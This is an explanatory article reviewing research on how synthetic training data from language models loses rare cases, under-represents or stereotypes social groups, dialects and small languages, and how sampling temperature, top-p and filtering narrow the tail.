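Most of these studies generated text only to measure it. Developers who build a training set usually try to make it varied, so their datasets could be more diverse than the text measured here. Concern about such data goes back at least to 2023, when Guo and colleagues published *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, about training language models on synthetic text.

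*TinyStories* (2023) introduced a collection of simple children's stories for training very small language models. Its creators found that plain requests for stories gave very repetitive results even at a high temperature, so they put three random words into each request. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) later found "once upon a time" in 59% of these stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. Many human children's stories begin the same way, and the researchers had no human collection to compare with, so the figures show repetition but don't establish that the stories differ from human ones. The researchers varied the requests more for their own dataset, where the most common four-word phrase was "took a deep breath", in 7.5% of the stories.

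In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Cosmopedia, a large pre-training dataset written by the model Mixtral, with Dolma, a collection of mostly human text. They measured each text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity ranged from about 1 to over 100 for the human texts but was below 14 for most of the synthetic ones. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. Some two-word sequences were also far more common in the synthetic data.

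Cosmopedia contains almost none of the high-perplexity text found in human data, but it isn't clear how much of that text a developer would want. High-perplexity text can be good writing on an obscure subject, a garbled web page or a list of part numbers. Cosmopedia also consists largely of textbook-style articles and stories, so some of the gap reflects what its creators requested.

The evidence is less one-sided for the instruction datasets used to train chatbots. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) lists a lexical diversity score, where higher means more varied wording, for samples of 10,000 items from each of 15 datasets. The seven human datasets score between 58 and 87 and average 70, while the eight synthetic ones score between 53 and 77 and average 64. Several synthetic datasets score higher than some human ones. However, the texts differ greatly in length, which can distort such scores,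 and the scores don't measure whether rare subjects are missing.

Real data can be repetitive too. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared the interests and traits of users in synthetic conversations with those of real users from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A random sample of real users was not always more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many real users asked only about coding. The researchers could select 5,000 real users who were more diverse than those in any of the synthetic datasets, but a group selected for diversity is not a fair sample of real users. They also measured diversity by average distance, which a rare user barely changes.

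The retailer's synthetic complaints should therefore be roughly as repetitive as the real ones, with rare kinds appearing at close to their real rates. If most real complaints are about late parcels, most synthetic ones should be too, even though this reduces variety.

### Extreme values

In numerical data, the rare items are often extreme values, such as a city of 20 million people or a web page with a billion visits. Quantities like city population and web traffic often follow a power law, in which a few very large values account for much of the total. A generator can produce a table that looks believable but contains too few of these very large values.

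*Can AI Invent Realistic Data?*, from the Luxembourg School of Business, asked GPT-4o for tables of 1,000 cities, web pages or companies, making each request five times. Some prompts asked only for realistic data, while others asked for a power law. The paper then fitted an exponent that measures how quickly the number of entries falls as their size increases, so a higher exponent means fewer very large entries.

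Plain requests gave power-law exponents of about 1.65 for cities and 1.68 for web visits, which the school considers plausible. Asking for a power law raised the exponents to about 3 for cities and companies, and to between 4 and 5 for web visits. A higher exponent means a lighter tail, so an instruction meant to produce a long tail made extreme values too rare. The web figures also fitted a power law poorly, with values clustered in steps. Checking whether an exponent is plausible is a weaker test than comparing the output with real data.

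Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, made that stricter comparison, also with GPT-4o. They ranked cities by population and estimated the Zipf exponent s, which is larger when the biggest cities are further ahead of the rest. The exponent was 1.115 for real US cities but only 0.477 for cities generated with a basic prompt. An exponent of 1.115 implies that the largest city has about 170 times as many people as the hundredth largest, while 0.477 implies only about nine times as many.

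A more detailed prompt, with information about the range and variety of real cities, raised s to 1.531, which is closer to the real value but too high. It makes the largest city over 1,100 times as big as the hundredth. The Luxembourg researchers got plausible results from plain requests, so the two studies don't support a consistent rule for wording the prompt. In both, though, changing the prompt greatly changed the number of extreme values.

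A table with roughly the right s can still have an unrealistic range of city sizes. In a separate test against Chinese cities, the largest city in tables written with the detailed prompt was about 460 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 7,200 times in real samples of 100 cities.

The density of built-up land in the generated cities also changed too smoothly with distance from the center. Zhang and colleagues found that density in real cities falls overall but rises again at a median of 19 points per city. The generated cities had a median of zero such points with both prompts, and a smooth curve fitted their data almost perfectly.

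## How social groups, dialects and small languages are under-represented

Synthetic data can under-represent a group of people in three ways. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 customers who complain to the retailer are deaf. The generator might write only three complaints from deaf customers, or none. It might write 100 that all describe the same problem with a telephone helpline. Or it might write 100 in which every customer mentions being deaf in the first sentence, even when the complaint is about a kettle. Counting the deaf customers would reveal only the first of these faults.

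### Missing or too rare

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) measures representation by dividing a group's share of the characters in generated stories by its share of the US population. A ratio of 1 means the two match. Among racial minorities, the median ratio ranged from 0.22 for characters of Middle Eastern or North African origin to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work. White characters had a ratio of 1.34 in these stories. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10.

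Generated data can leave out some groups entirely. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each, of the kind medical students might practise on. Neither model produced anyone under 25, and the oldest patient was 47 in one set and 56 in the other. People under 25 or over 59 make up about 53% of the population of England and Wales. One of the models made 232 of its 250 patients male and used only nine different full names.

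An estimate based on patients' names put the other model's White British share at 74.4%, the same as in the census, but found no Black or Asian patients, who should have made up 12.7%. This gap is less certain than the one in ages, because many Black British people have names like John Smith. Still, matching the census for one group doesn't guarantee a match for others. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* reports that researchers rarely check even vignettes based on real patients against population figures.

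In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked for the characters' caste. In birth stories from the plainest of these prompts, the share of castes outside the government's categories for disadvantaged groups was 34 to 54 percentage points higher than in the population. Hindus were also over-represented in every state, while Muslims, who are 14% of India's population, hardly appeared.

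Seth and colleagues argue that scarce training data can't explain this, since Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims. They suspect that a group only slightly more common in the training data almost completely dominates the output, but they could not confirm this because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

### Wrong combinations

A dataset about people also has to combine their characteristics correctly. In *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, Sidorenko (2025) asked GPT-4o for tables of Californians by age and ethnicity, with ethnicity matching the state's population. These are the percentages for the youngest and oldest age groups when the model wrote whole tables at once.

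| Ethnic group | Under 18, real | Under 18, generated | 65 and over, real | 65 and over, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 51.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 15.1 |
| White | 23.8 | 16.8 | 53.0 | 17.0 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13.4 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Black | 5.0 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 17.7 |
| Native American | 0.4 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| Multiracial or other | 5.5 | 16.8 | 1.4 | 15.9 |

The generated groups are almost equal in size, which makes Native American children about 36 times too common. This error would raise a diversity score, because the effective number of ethnic groups among children is 6.0 in the generated population and 3.6 in the real one. The link between age and ethnicity is also almost absent from the generated data. Real Californian children are more than twice as likely to be Latino as people over 65 are, but in the generated population they are only slightly more likely.

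Generating the table one cell at a time produced the opposite error. More than 95% of the people in two age groups were Asian or Pacific Islander, and the results included nobody from the other three age groups. When Sidorenko, who works for the synthetic-data company Mostly AI, asked the same model for percentages and sampled the rows from them, 48.1% of the children were Latino. The model could produce roughly the right percentages, but the rows it generated itself did not match them.

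Marriages in the Indian stories show a similar loss of connection. Couples from different caste groups were far more common than in real life, and Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo chose the two partners' castes independently. If group i has share pᵢ, independent choices give a mixed couple with probability

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If people chose spouses without regard to caste, two-thirds of marriages among three equally large castes would be between castes. Most Indians marry within their caste, but the rates of intermarriage in the stories were largely what random pairing would produce. A generator could therefore include every caste in the right numbers and still be wrong about who marries whom.

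### Members who are too alike

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares the answers of 3,200 people in the United States with those of four models from 2023. The study covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers told each model to answer as a person with a given identity, and collected 100 answers to each question. One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today.

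The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly all four measures. When the researchers placed the answers on five-point scales, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three of the points. Answers that models wrote as non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 brought its share of unusual words up to the human level, but only because the text became incoherent. Its answers were still less varied than people's on the other three measures.

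Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards likely text. However, a model best meets the usual training objective when its probabilities match those in its data, so the objective alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. The study also compares one model with many people, so some narrowing would be expected for any group. Researchers have to compare the groups with each other to tell whether the narrowing is worse for minorities.

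In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared answers written by people with answers generated by language models. They asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", without mentioning AI. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as a person matching each participant. They used four versions of the prompt, ranging from one that gave only the participant's race to one that added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 756 human answers and 9,072 answers from 1,512 personas.

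The diversity score is based on the average distance between the embeddings of a group's answers. When the prompt specified only race, the scores were as follows:

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

People in all five groups gave similarly varied answers, but the models' answers varied much more for White personas than for the others. The prompt left out everything else that distinguished one participant from another, so a gap between models and people is to be expected. The differences between groups in the models' scores are more informative, because every group received the same kind of prompt. Across all groups, the full profile raised the models' score from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the human score of 1.910.

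The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret. Under the formula printed in the paper, a group with this many answers could not score much above 1, so the published scores must be on some other scale.

The audit also included a novelty score, which was 0.334 for the models' American Indian personas and 0.060 for their White ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues took this to mean that the models give each race very different themes. But the score is the difference between the variety within a group and the variety of the whole collection, so a group can also score high because its personas are alike. The models' language was far more complex than people's (1.717 against 0.656), but meaning changed from one sentence to the next by almost the same amount in both.

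### Stereotyped markers

The words in the personas are clearer evidence of different themes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in each group, with the White personas as the baseline. In the models' answers, the distinctive words included "jazz", "resilience" and "Atlanta" for Black personas, "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom" for American Indian ones, and "abuela" and "salsa" for Hispanic ones. White personas had "hiking", "husband" and "town". The real participants' distinctive words were more ordinary, including "career" and "tech" for Black participants, "anime" and "math" for Asian ones, and "science" and "god" for Hispanic ones.

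The comparison is slightly unfair because the models' prompts began by stating a race, as in "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the participants were not reminded of theirs just before being asked about their day. But the prompts for White personas also stated a race, and those personas still talked about hiking. Racial terms also remained prominent when the prompt gave a full profile, which included many other details the model could have written about.

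Most of this stereotyping is flattering, so a filter for insults would let it through. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier scored the Hispanic personas 0.81 on average, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models portray a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine it. They compared the models' answers with those of group members and those of outsiders asked to answer as members. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons for personas with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary personas and 23 for White personas. The effect is therefore not limited to minorities.

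When GPT-4 discussed immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Outsiders may well imagine such an answer, because the disability is all they know about the person. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", often brought its answers closer to those of real members of the group, but differences remained.

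### Groups that appear too often

Stereotypes can also make a group too common in generated text. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4 over-represented Black patients in medical vignettes about certain diseases. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The two models generated 36,000 vignettes about 18 conditions, and every prompt specified a US population.

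Compared with published estimates, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, up from 15 for GPT-4. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also under-represented Hispanic patients, by medians of 14 and 9 points respectively, and women, by 27 and 23. The prompts used with GPT-4 were slightly different, so the increase since GPT-4 is less certain than the over-representation of Black patients itself.

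A sample of 20 DeepSeek-R1 vignettes suggests how the excess arises. When choosing a patient, the model noted that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group but never referred to percentages. This may be a reasonable way to pick one typical patient. Over thousands of vignettes, however, it makes a disease that is somewhat more common in one group appear almost exclusive to that group, and a student model trained on the vignettes would learn this false link.

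The direction of the error depends on the model and the setting. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that three Chinese models favored male, Han, educated and high-income patients. The worst case for sex was high blood pressure, where 79.2% of one model's patients were male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

Women are sometimes over-represented in generated stories. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT over-represented them even in some stereotypically male occupations, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. Deliberate correction can also lead to over-representation. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote about people in 25 occupations using a method intended to balance gender and ethnicity. Women were over-represented in 68% of the occupations and men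 in none.

### Dialects

African American English has its own grammatical rules, such as an uninflected "be" for habits ("he be walking to school"). De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between speakers of the dialect and asked for the next turn, without mentioning dialect. A classifier for five grammatical features found at least one in 14% of the real next turns, but in only 7.5% of those written by GPT-4.1 mini and 5.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

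With only 100 real turns, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, so the shortfall may be small or large. The models also received a one-line summary of what the speaker should say, and the example the researchers give is in standard English, which may have made the models less likely to use the dialect. Gemini with reasoning on was the best of the models at identifying the dialect's features but used them least, so an inability to recognize the dialect doesn't explain its shortfall.

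Asking for the dialect by name doesn't produce the right mixture either. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared life stories that three models wrote as African American interviewees with transcripts of real interviews.

| Occurrences per 10,000 sentences | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
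| "ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Double negatives ("I don't never") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Two of the models overused "ain't", perhaps the best-known of the three features, and underused the other two. GPT-4o mini almost never used "ain't". In a small sample that Dunlap and McCoy read, the stories often featured absent fathers, violent neighborhoods, and escape through basketball or the army. The models were asked for a life story, whereas the real interviews were conversations, and this difference may have encouraged such drama.

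In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), however, human raters found model-written African American English about as authentic as a human baseline, and sometimes more so. This is compatible with Dunlap and McCoy's results, because the raters judged individual passages, while Dunlap and McCoy counted features across thousands of sentences.

Starting from real text protects only partly against this. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that rewriting by language models made styles more alike while preserving the overall meaning. If the retailer has a model tidy up real complaints, the rewritten versions may still describe the customers' problems but lose the signs of where the customers come from.

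### Small languages

The same amount of generated text makes up a larger share of all text in a small language, because there is less human text. A million generated pages would be 1% of the total in a language with 99 million human pages, but half in a language with one million. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* to argue that model collapse will affect poorly resourced communities first and most severely. These communities include those that lack money or computing power as well as those with little text online.

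Their own data address only one step in their argument, that small languages lie in the tail of multilingual data. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages and found higher perplexity for Indonesian and Albanian than for English and French. When they added generated sentences, the languages' perplexities fell and began to overlap, and those for Swedish and Polish shifted most. The researchers call these results preliminary. GPT-2 learned mostly from English, so it would predict Albanian poorly in any case, and a shift in perplexity doesn't show which words or ideas a language has lost.

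Jarvis and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that repeated training on generated text erodes the tail of the distribution. They also cite an estimate that training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training itself if its writers were paid. At that price, many communities could not afford large amounts of new human text.

The conclusion depends most on the inference that poorer communities will end up with a higher proportion of generated text. Jarvis and colleagues infer this because they expect the amount of generated text to grow with a language's number of speakers, and the amount of human text to grow with its speakers' wealth. They present no measurements of these proportions. They also accept that if every language ended up with the same proportion, large languages might suffer first.

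### Adding minority examples on purpose

Generating text in a small language may still be better than generating none. Jarvis and colleagues think synthetic text from a community is probably better than letting its share of the data shrink, though they worry that the synthetic text will degrade the community's own data.

There is some evidence that deliberately adding dialects to training data helps. *DialectLLM* (2026) introduced synthetic conversations in many varieties of English, checked by native-speaker linguists. Training on them improved models' performance on dialect tasks, including tasks that use naturally occurring text. The linguists also thought that models should understand dialect in users' messages, but that there were up to 90% of the features in a standard database of English varieties that models should not reproduce. The retailer's generator writes as customers, so it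 needs to use those features in complaints even if the company's replies don't.

For small languages, *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites research in which classifiers trained on model-written data performed better than those trained on machine-translated data. Projects such as *BhashaKritika* (2025) now generate large amounts of text in Indian languages, with attention to local context. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) tries to widen the vocabulary of such text by giving the model word lists compiled by people.

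Generated text can mention a group often enough and still portray it inaccurately. When Seth and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo its earlier stories and asked for another, disadvantaged groups became more common in some states and over-represented in Rajasthan and Odisha. But many of the Odisha stories called a ritual "tribal" without naming a tribe, and invented caste names were most frequent there, at 18.2%. Counting how often each group appears, as a census does, would miss these errors and show an improvement.

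Generating data from real sources reduces invention, but those sources have gaps too. *UPDESH* (2025) warns that its dataset in 13 Indian languages, which draws mainly on Wikipedia for cultural knowledge, may favor well-documented urban customs over those of rural and minority communities.

People from the affected group could spot such gaps, but developers seldom start from those people's needs. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers that describe how to generate synthetic text. About half mentioned diversity, and eight addressed problems of non-dominant groups. Only one started from the needs of particular users, in this case online shoppers in regions with low English proficiency, whose misspelled searches often failed to find what they wanted.

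## How limited data, sampling settings and filters remove rare cases

A generator can lose rare cases without favoring any subject over another. The cases may be missing from the text it learned from, the sampling program may hardly ever draw them, or a filter may discard them. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish tail cutting, which removes every item beyond some frequency rank k, from tail narrowing, which makes rare items rarer but leaves them possible.

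### What a finite sample leaves out

Suppose a generator learns from T₀ examples drawn at random from real data and simply copies the frequencies it finds. An item with probability pᵢ appears about T₀ × pᵢ times, so items for which this number is well below 1 will mostly be missing. Under Zipf's law pᵢ is proportional to i⁻ˢ, so the number falls to around 1 where iˢ is about T₀. The last rank that the generator is likely to have seen is therefore

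k ≈ T₀^(1/s)

This requires s to be above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an unlimited number of items could not sum to 1.

With s = 1.5 and a million examples, k is about 10,000. Items beyond that rank make up about 0.8% of real cases and are probably missing from the generator's training data. Reducing that share tenfold would take a thousand times as many examples.

The cutoff is gradual. An item of probability p is absent from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N. In this example, the item of rank 1,000 is almost certain to appear among the million examples, the item of rank 10,000 has a 32% chance of appearing, and the item of rank 100,000 has a 1.2% chance. If the item of rank 100,000 does appear, a single appearance makes it about 80 times as common in the sample as in reality.

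The same formula applies to the dataset that the generator writes. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes plenty of complaints about ferries. But if the model writes them at the real rate of one in 10,000, the retailer's 10,000 complaints have a 37% chance of containing none. The engineer would need about 30,000 complaints to bring that chance down to 5%.

Language models can write sentences that were not in their training data, so they might produce rare cases that the data lacks. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million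 sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. The new models underestimated the probability of the fresh sentences, especially the rarer ones. More training data reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

Some shortfall was inevitable, because any imperfect model must, on average, give sentences drawn from a language lower log-probabilities than the language itself does. It is more informative that the shortfall grew with rarity, and that the models gave too much probability to sentences the researchers had altered to make them ill-formed, rather than to common sentences. The models were small by current standards, but their task was also easier than learning English, because the language was generated by a network of the same type.

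Dohmatob and colleagues studied a network that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which each answer can be checked. For random pairs, the divisors follow Zipf's law with s = 2. After about 300 million examples written in base 10, the network could correctly identify only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. When the answer was one of the others, it gave the largest divisor it had learned that also divided the right answer, so for 210 and 140 it answered 10 instead of 70. Networks trained on a billion correct examples mastered 31 divisors. Rarity was not the only reason for the gaps, since the first network had learned 16 but not 3, which is much more common but harder to recognize in base 10. Because the network replaced the divisors it had not learned with more common ones, the common ones became even more frequent in its output.

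### How sampling settings cut or narrow the tail

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens, whereas temperature leaves every token possible, and gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range of p. If a generator picked an item from a Zipf distribution with s = 1.5 in a single draw, top-p sampling would leave about 230 items at p = 0.95 and about 60 at p = 0.9. Either setting removes far more items than the finite sample did, which reached rank 10,000.

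A generator rarely chooses a subject in a single draw. A complaint about an island ferry can start in many ways, and top-p sampling may block some of them but not others, so the subject becomes rarer instead of impossible. Dohmatob and colleagues saw this in a simulated language where each token depends only on the previous one. Top-p at 0.95 cut the tail at every step but only narrowed the tail of perplexities for whole sequences. The losses also add up over a text. If top-p removes 5% of the probability at each of 20 steps, only 36% of the texts that the model would otherwise write can still appear word for word.

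The effect of temperature follows from the softmax formula, because dividing every score by τ is the same as raising the probabilities at τ = 1 to the power 1/τ and rescaling them. Zipf's law therefore becomes

qᵢ ∝ (i⁻ˢ)^(1/τ) = i^(−s/τ)

and the exponent changes from s to s/τ. A temperature below 1 makes the exponent larger and the tail lighter. (The paper's text links narrowing to temperatures above 1, but its own formula implies the opposite.) For s = 1.5, the results are as follows:

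| Temperature | Zipf exponent | Share of output beyond rank 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.77% |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 0.15% |
| 0.7 | 2.14 | 0.0015% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.00005% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the tail's share about 500-fold. Among 10,000 generated texts, the expected number from beyond rank 10,000 falls from 77 to 0.15. All of these items remain possible, but most datasets of this size would contain none of them, so in practice the engineer could not tell the lower temperature from a cutoff that excludes them entirely.

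The formula is exact only if the generator picks the item in one draw. Suppose 90% of complaints are about late parcels and 10% are about ferries, split equally among ten islands. At τ = 0.5, a generator that chooses among all 11 subjects in one draw reduces each island's share from 1% to 0.012%. If it first chooses between parcels and ferries and then picks an island, each island's share falls only to 0.12%, because temperature does not change the odds between equally likely options.

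Developers may unintentionally narrow the tail by using a default or recommended temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists default temperatures of 0.6 for one Llama 3.1 model, 0.8 for the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces. Mistral recommends 0.15 for some of its models. At 0.15, an exponent of s = 1.5 would rise to 10, and the most common item would make up 99.9% of the output. Such a setting is unsuitable for generating 10,000 different answers, though it may suit someone who wants one reliable answer.

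In a 2024 conference paper, Dohmatob and colleagues also looked for these effects in a real language model, Llama 2, released a year earlier. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, gave it the first 96 tokens of each passage and had it write the next 32, using several combinations of top-p and temperature. Fewer of the generated continuations than of the original ones had high perplexity. But the researchers measured perplexity with Llama 2 itself, which probably assigns low perplexity to text from its own fine-tuned version. The measurement also doesn't show which subjects were missing.

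### Why a higher temperature adds errors faster than subjects

A low temperature removes rare items, but raising it also makes mistakes more likely, because the tail of a model's distribution contains both. In a made-up example, a model writing a complaint reaches a point where ten common words would fit, each with a probability of 9%. Another 90 words would also fit, with a probability of 0.1% each, and 50,000 tokens that make no sense share the remaining 1%.

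| Setting | Common words | Rare words that fit | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.7 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| τ = 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| τ = 1.3 | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| τ = 1.3, then top-p at 0.95 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Top-p at 0.95, then τ = 1.3 | 86% | 14% | 0 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 doubles the share of rare words that fit, but it multiplies the share of nonsense by 15. A higher temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, and there are 50,000 of them. The chance that 20 such steps produce no nonsense falls from 82% to 4%. LeBrun and colleagues' results suggest that real models give ill-formed text too much probability even before anyone raises the temperature.

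The rare words that fit may not introduce new subjects either. Many are just less common ways to say that a parcel was late. This may help explain why GPT-4's answers at a temperature of 1.4 were still less varied than people's on most of Wang and colleagues' measures.

Top-p can remove the nonsense, but the result depends on whether the program applies it before or after temperature. When the program applies top-p first, it also removes 40 of the 90 rare words that fit. When it applies temperature first, about two-thirds of the nonsense tokens pass the cutoff, because temperature has already raised their probabilities. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) criticizes existing methods because a higher temperature adds noise from the tail along with variety among plausible tokens. It proposes a cutoff that stays the same at every temperature, so that temperature controls only the variety.

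La Rosa tested how raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 affected the accuracy of 13 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten possible answers to each question. Six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost accuracy because many more of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they chose wrong answers more often. All the sampled Llama 3.1 responses that hit the limit at 1.3 had broken down into degenerate text.

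Truncation methods such as top-p recovered most of this loss. On the fragile models, the best method for each test brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. The tests have one correct answer per question, so they measure how much accuracy a high temperature removes but not how much variety it adds. The loss also depends on how developers trained the model. Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama 3.1 lost 38. The retailer's engineer would therefore have to test the chosen generator before raising its temperature.

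### How filters change the proportions

Developers usually filter the output before they train on it. If a filter accepts a fraction aᵢ of the items of kind i, that kind's share of the filtered dataset is

qᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

A filter preserves the proportions of different kinds of complaints only if it accepts every kind at the same rate. Suppose rare kinds make up 10% of the generated complaints, and the filter accepts 90% of common complaints but only 30% of rare ones. The rare complaints' share then falls to 3.6%. If the filter accepts none of them, it removes the tail of the distribution.

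*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for generating synthetic data, warns that filtering can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases. A quality score could easily do this to the retailer's data. It could reject a complaint of three words in capitals as poor writing, although some real customers complain that way.

Removing duplicates can raise or lower the share of rare cases. Exact copies are mostly of common items, so removing them raises the share of rare ones. But programs that remove near-copies may also delete a complaint about the ferry to Foula because it resembles one about the ferry to Sark. A similarity threshold of 0.8 would be risky, since Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that many pairs of answers with different ideas scored above it.

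Even a filter that makes no mistakes can reduce the proportion of rare cases. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) had models solve mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with the right final answer. Compared with the original training data, the filtered data had a lower proportion of difficult problems, shorter solutions and fewer high-perplexity solutions. For example, if a model attempts each problem eight times, and solves an easy one 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, it produces an average of 7.2 correct solutions to the easy problem and 0.4 to the hard one, and about two times out of three it produces none for the hard one. Adding a reference solution for each problem that the model had failed to solve improved the models trained on the data.

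### Filtering by agreement with a small reference set

Another filter keeps the generated items that most resemble a set of real ones. This is risky if the real set is small or lopsided. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their records, so they can compare synthetic data only with their own.

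In the main experiment, an image generator went through ten rounds of training. In each round it produced 200,000 images, a filter kept 50,000 of them, and the next training set was a random sample of everything kept so far. The reference sets were divided unevenly, so that each over-represented some categories. Recall measures variety as the fraction of real images that fall within the range of the generator's output.

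| Images kept in each round | Recall, CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | Recall, STL-10 (objects and animals) | Recall, CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the reference set's average | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Best match to the reference set's spread | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Most typical of each cluster of generated images | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Best match to several reference sets combined | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

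The last row shows the better of two methods the researchers designed to combine information from several organizations without sharing their raw data. It had the highest recall on all three collections.

The evidence that lopsided filters reduce variety is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, all three standard filters had lower recall than random selection. On STL-10 they matched or slightly exceeded it, and on faces they were clearly better. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a biased reference set preserves their basic features. The cluster method, as the paper describes it, doesn't use a reference set, so its low recall on CIFAR-10 must have another cause. It may be that choosing typical images reduces variety whatever they are compared with.

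In a more extreme test, the reference set contained only airplanes. Airplanes then took up a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training data, and the other nine categories shrank. In simulations with numerical data, the researchers added each round's output to the earlier data. After 200 rounds without a filter, the spread of the data was within 6% of its original value. When a filter kept the samples nearest a fixed point, the spread fell to less than 15% of its original value, and larger samples did not prevent this.

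In the paper's one test on text, Qiao and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 on its own news summaries, keeping those that shared the most words with a reference set about technology. The resulting models did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly chosen summaries. The researchers present this as a narrow check of the mechanism, not a general test of language models.

### When verification helps

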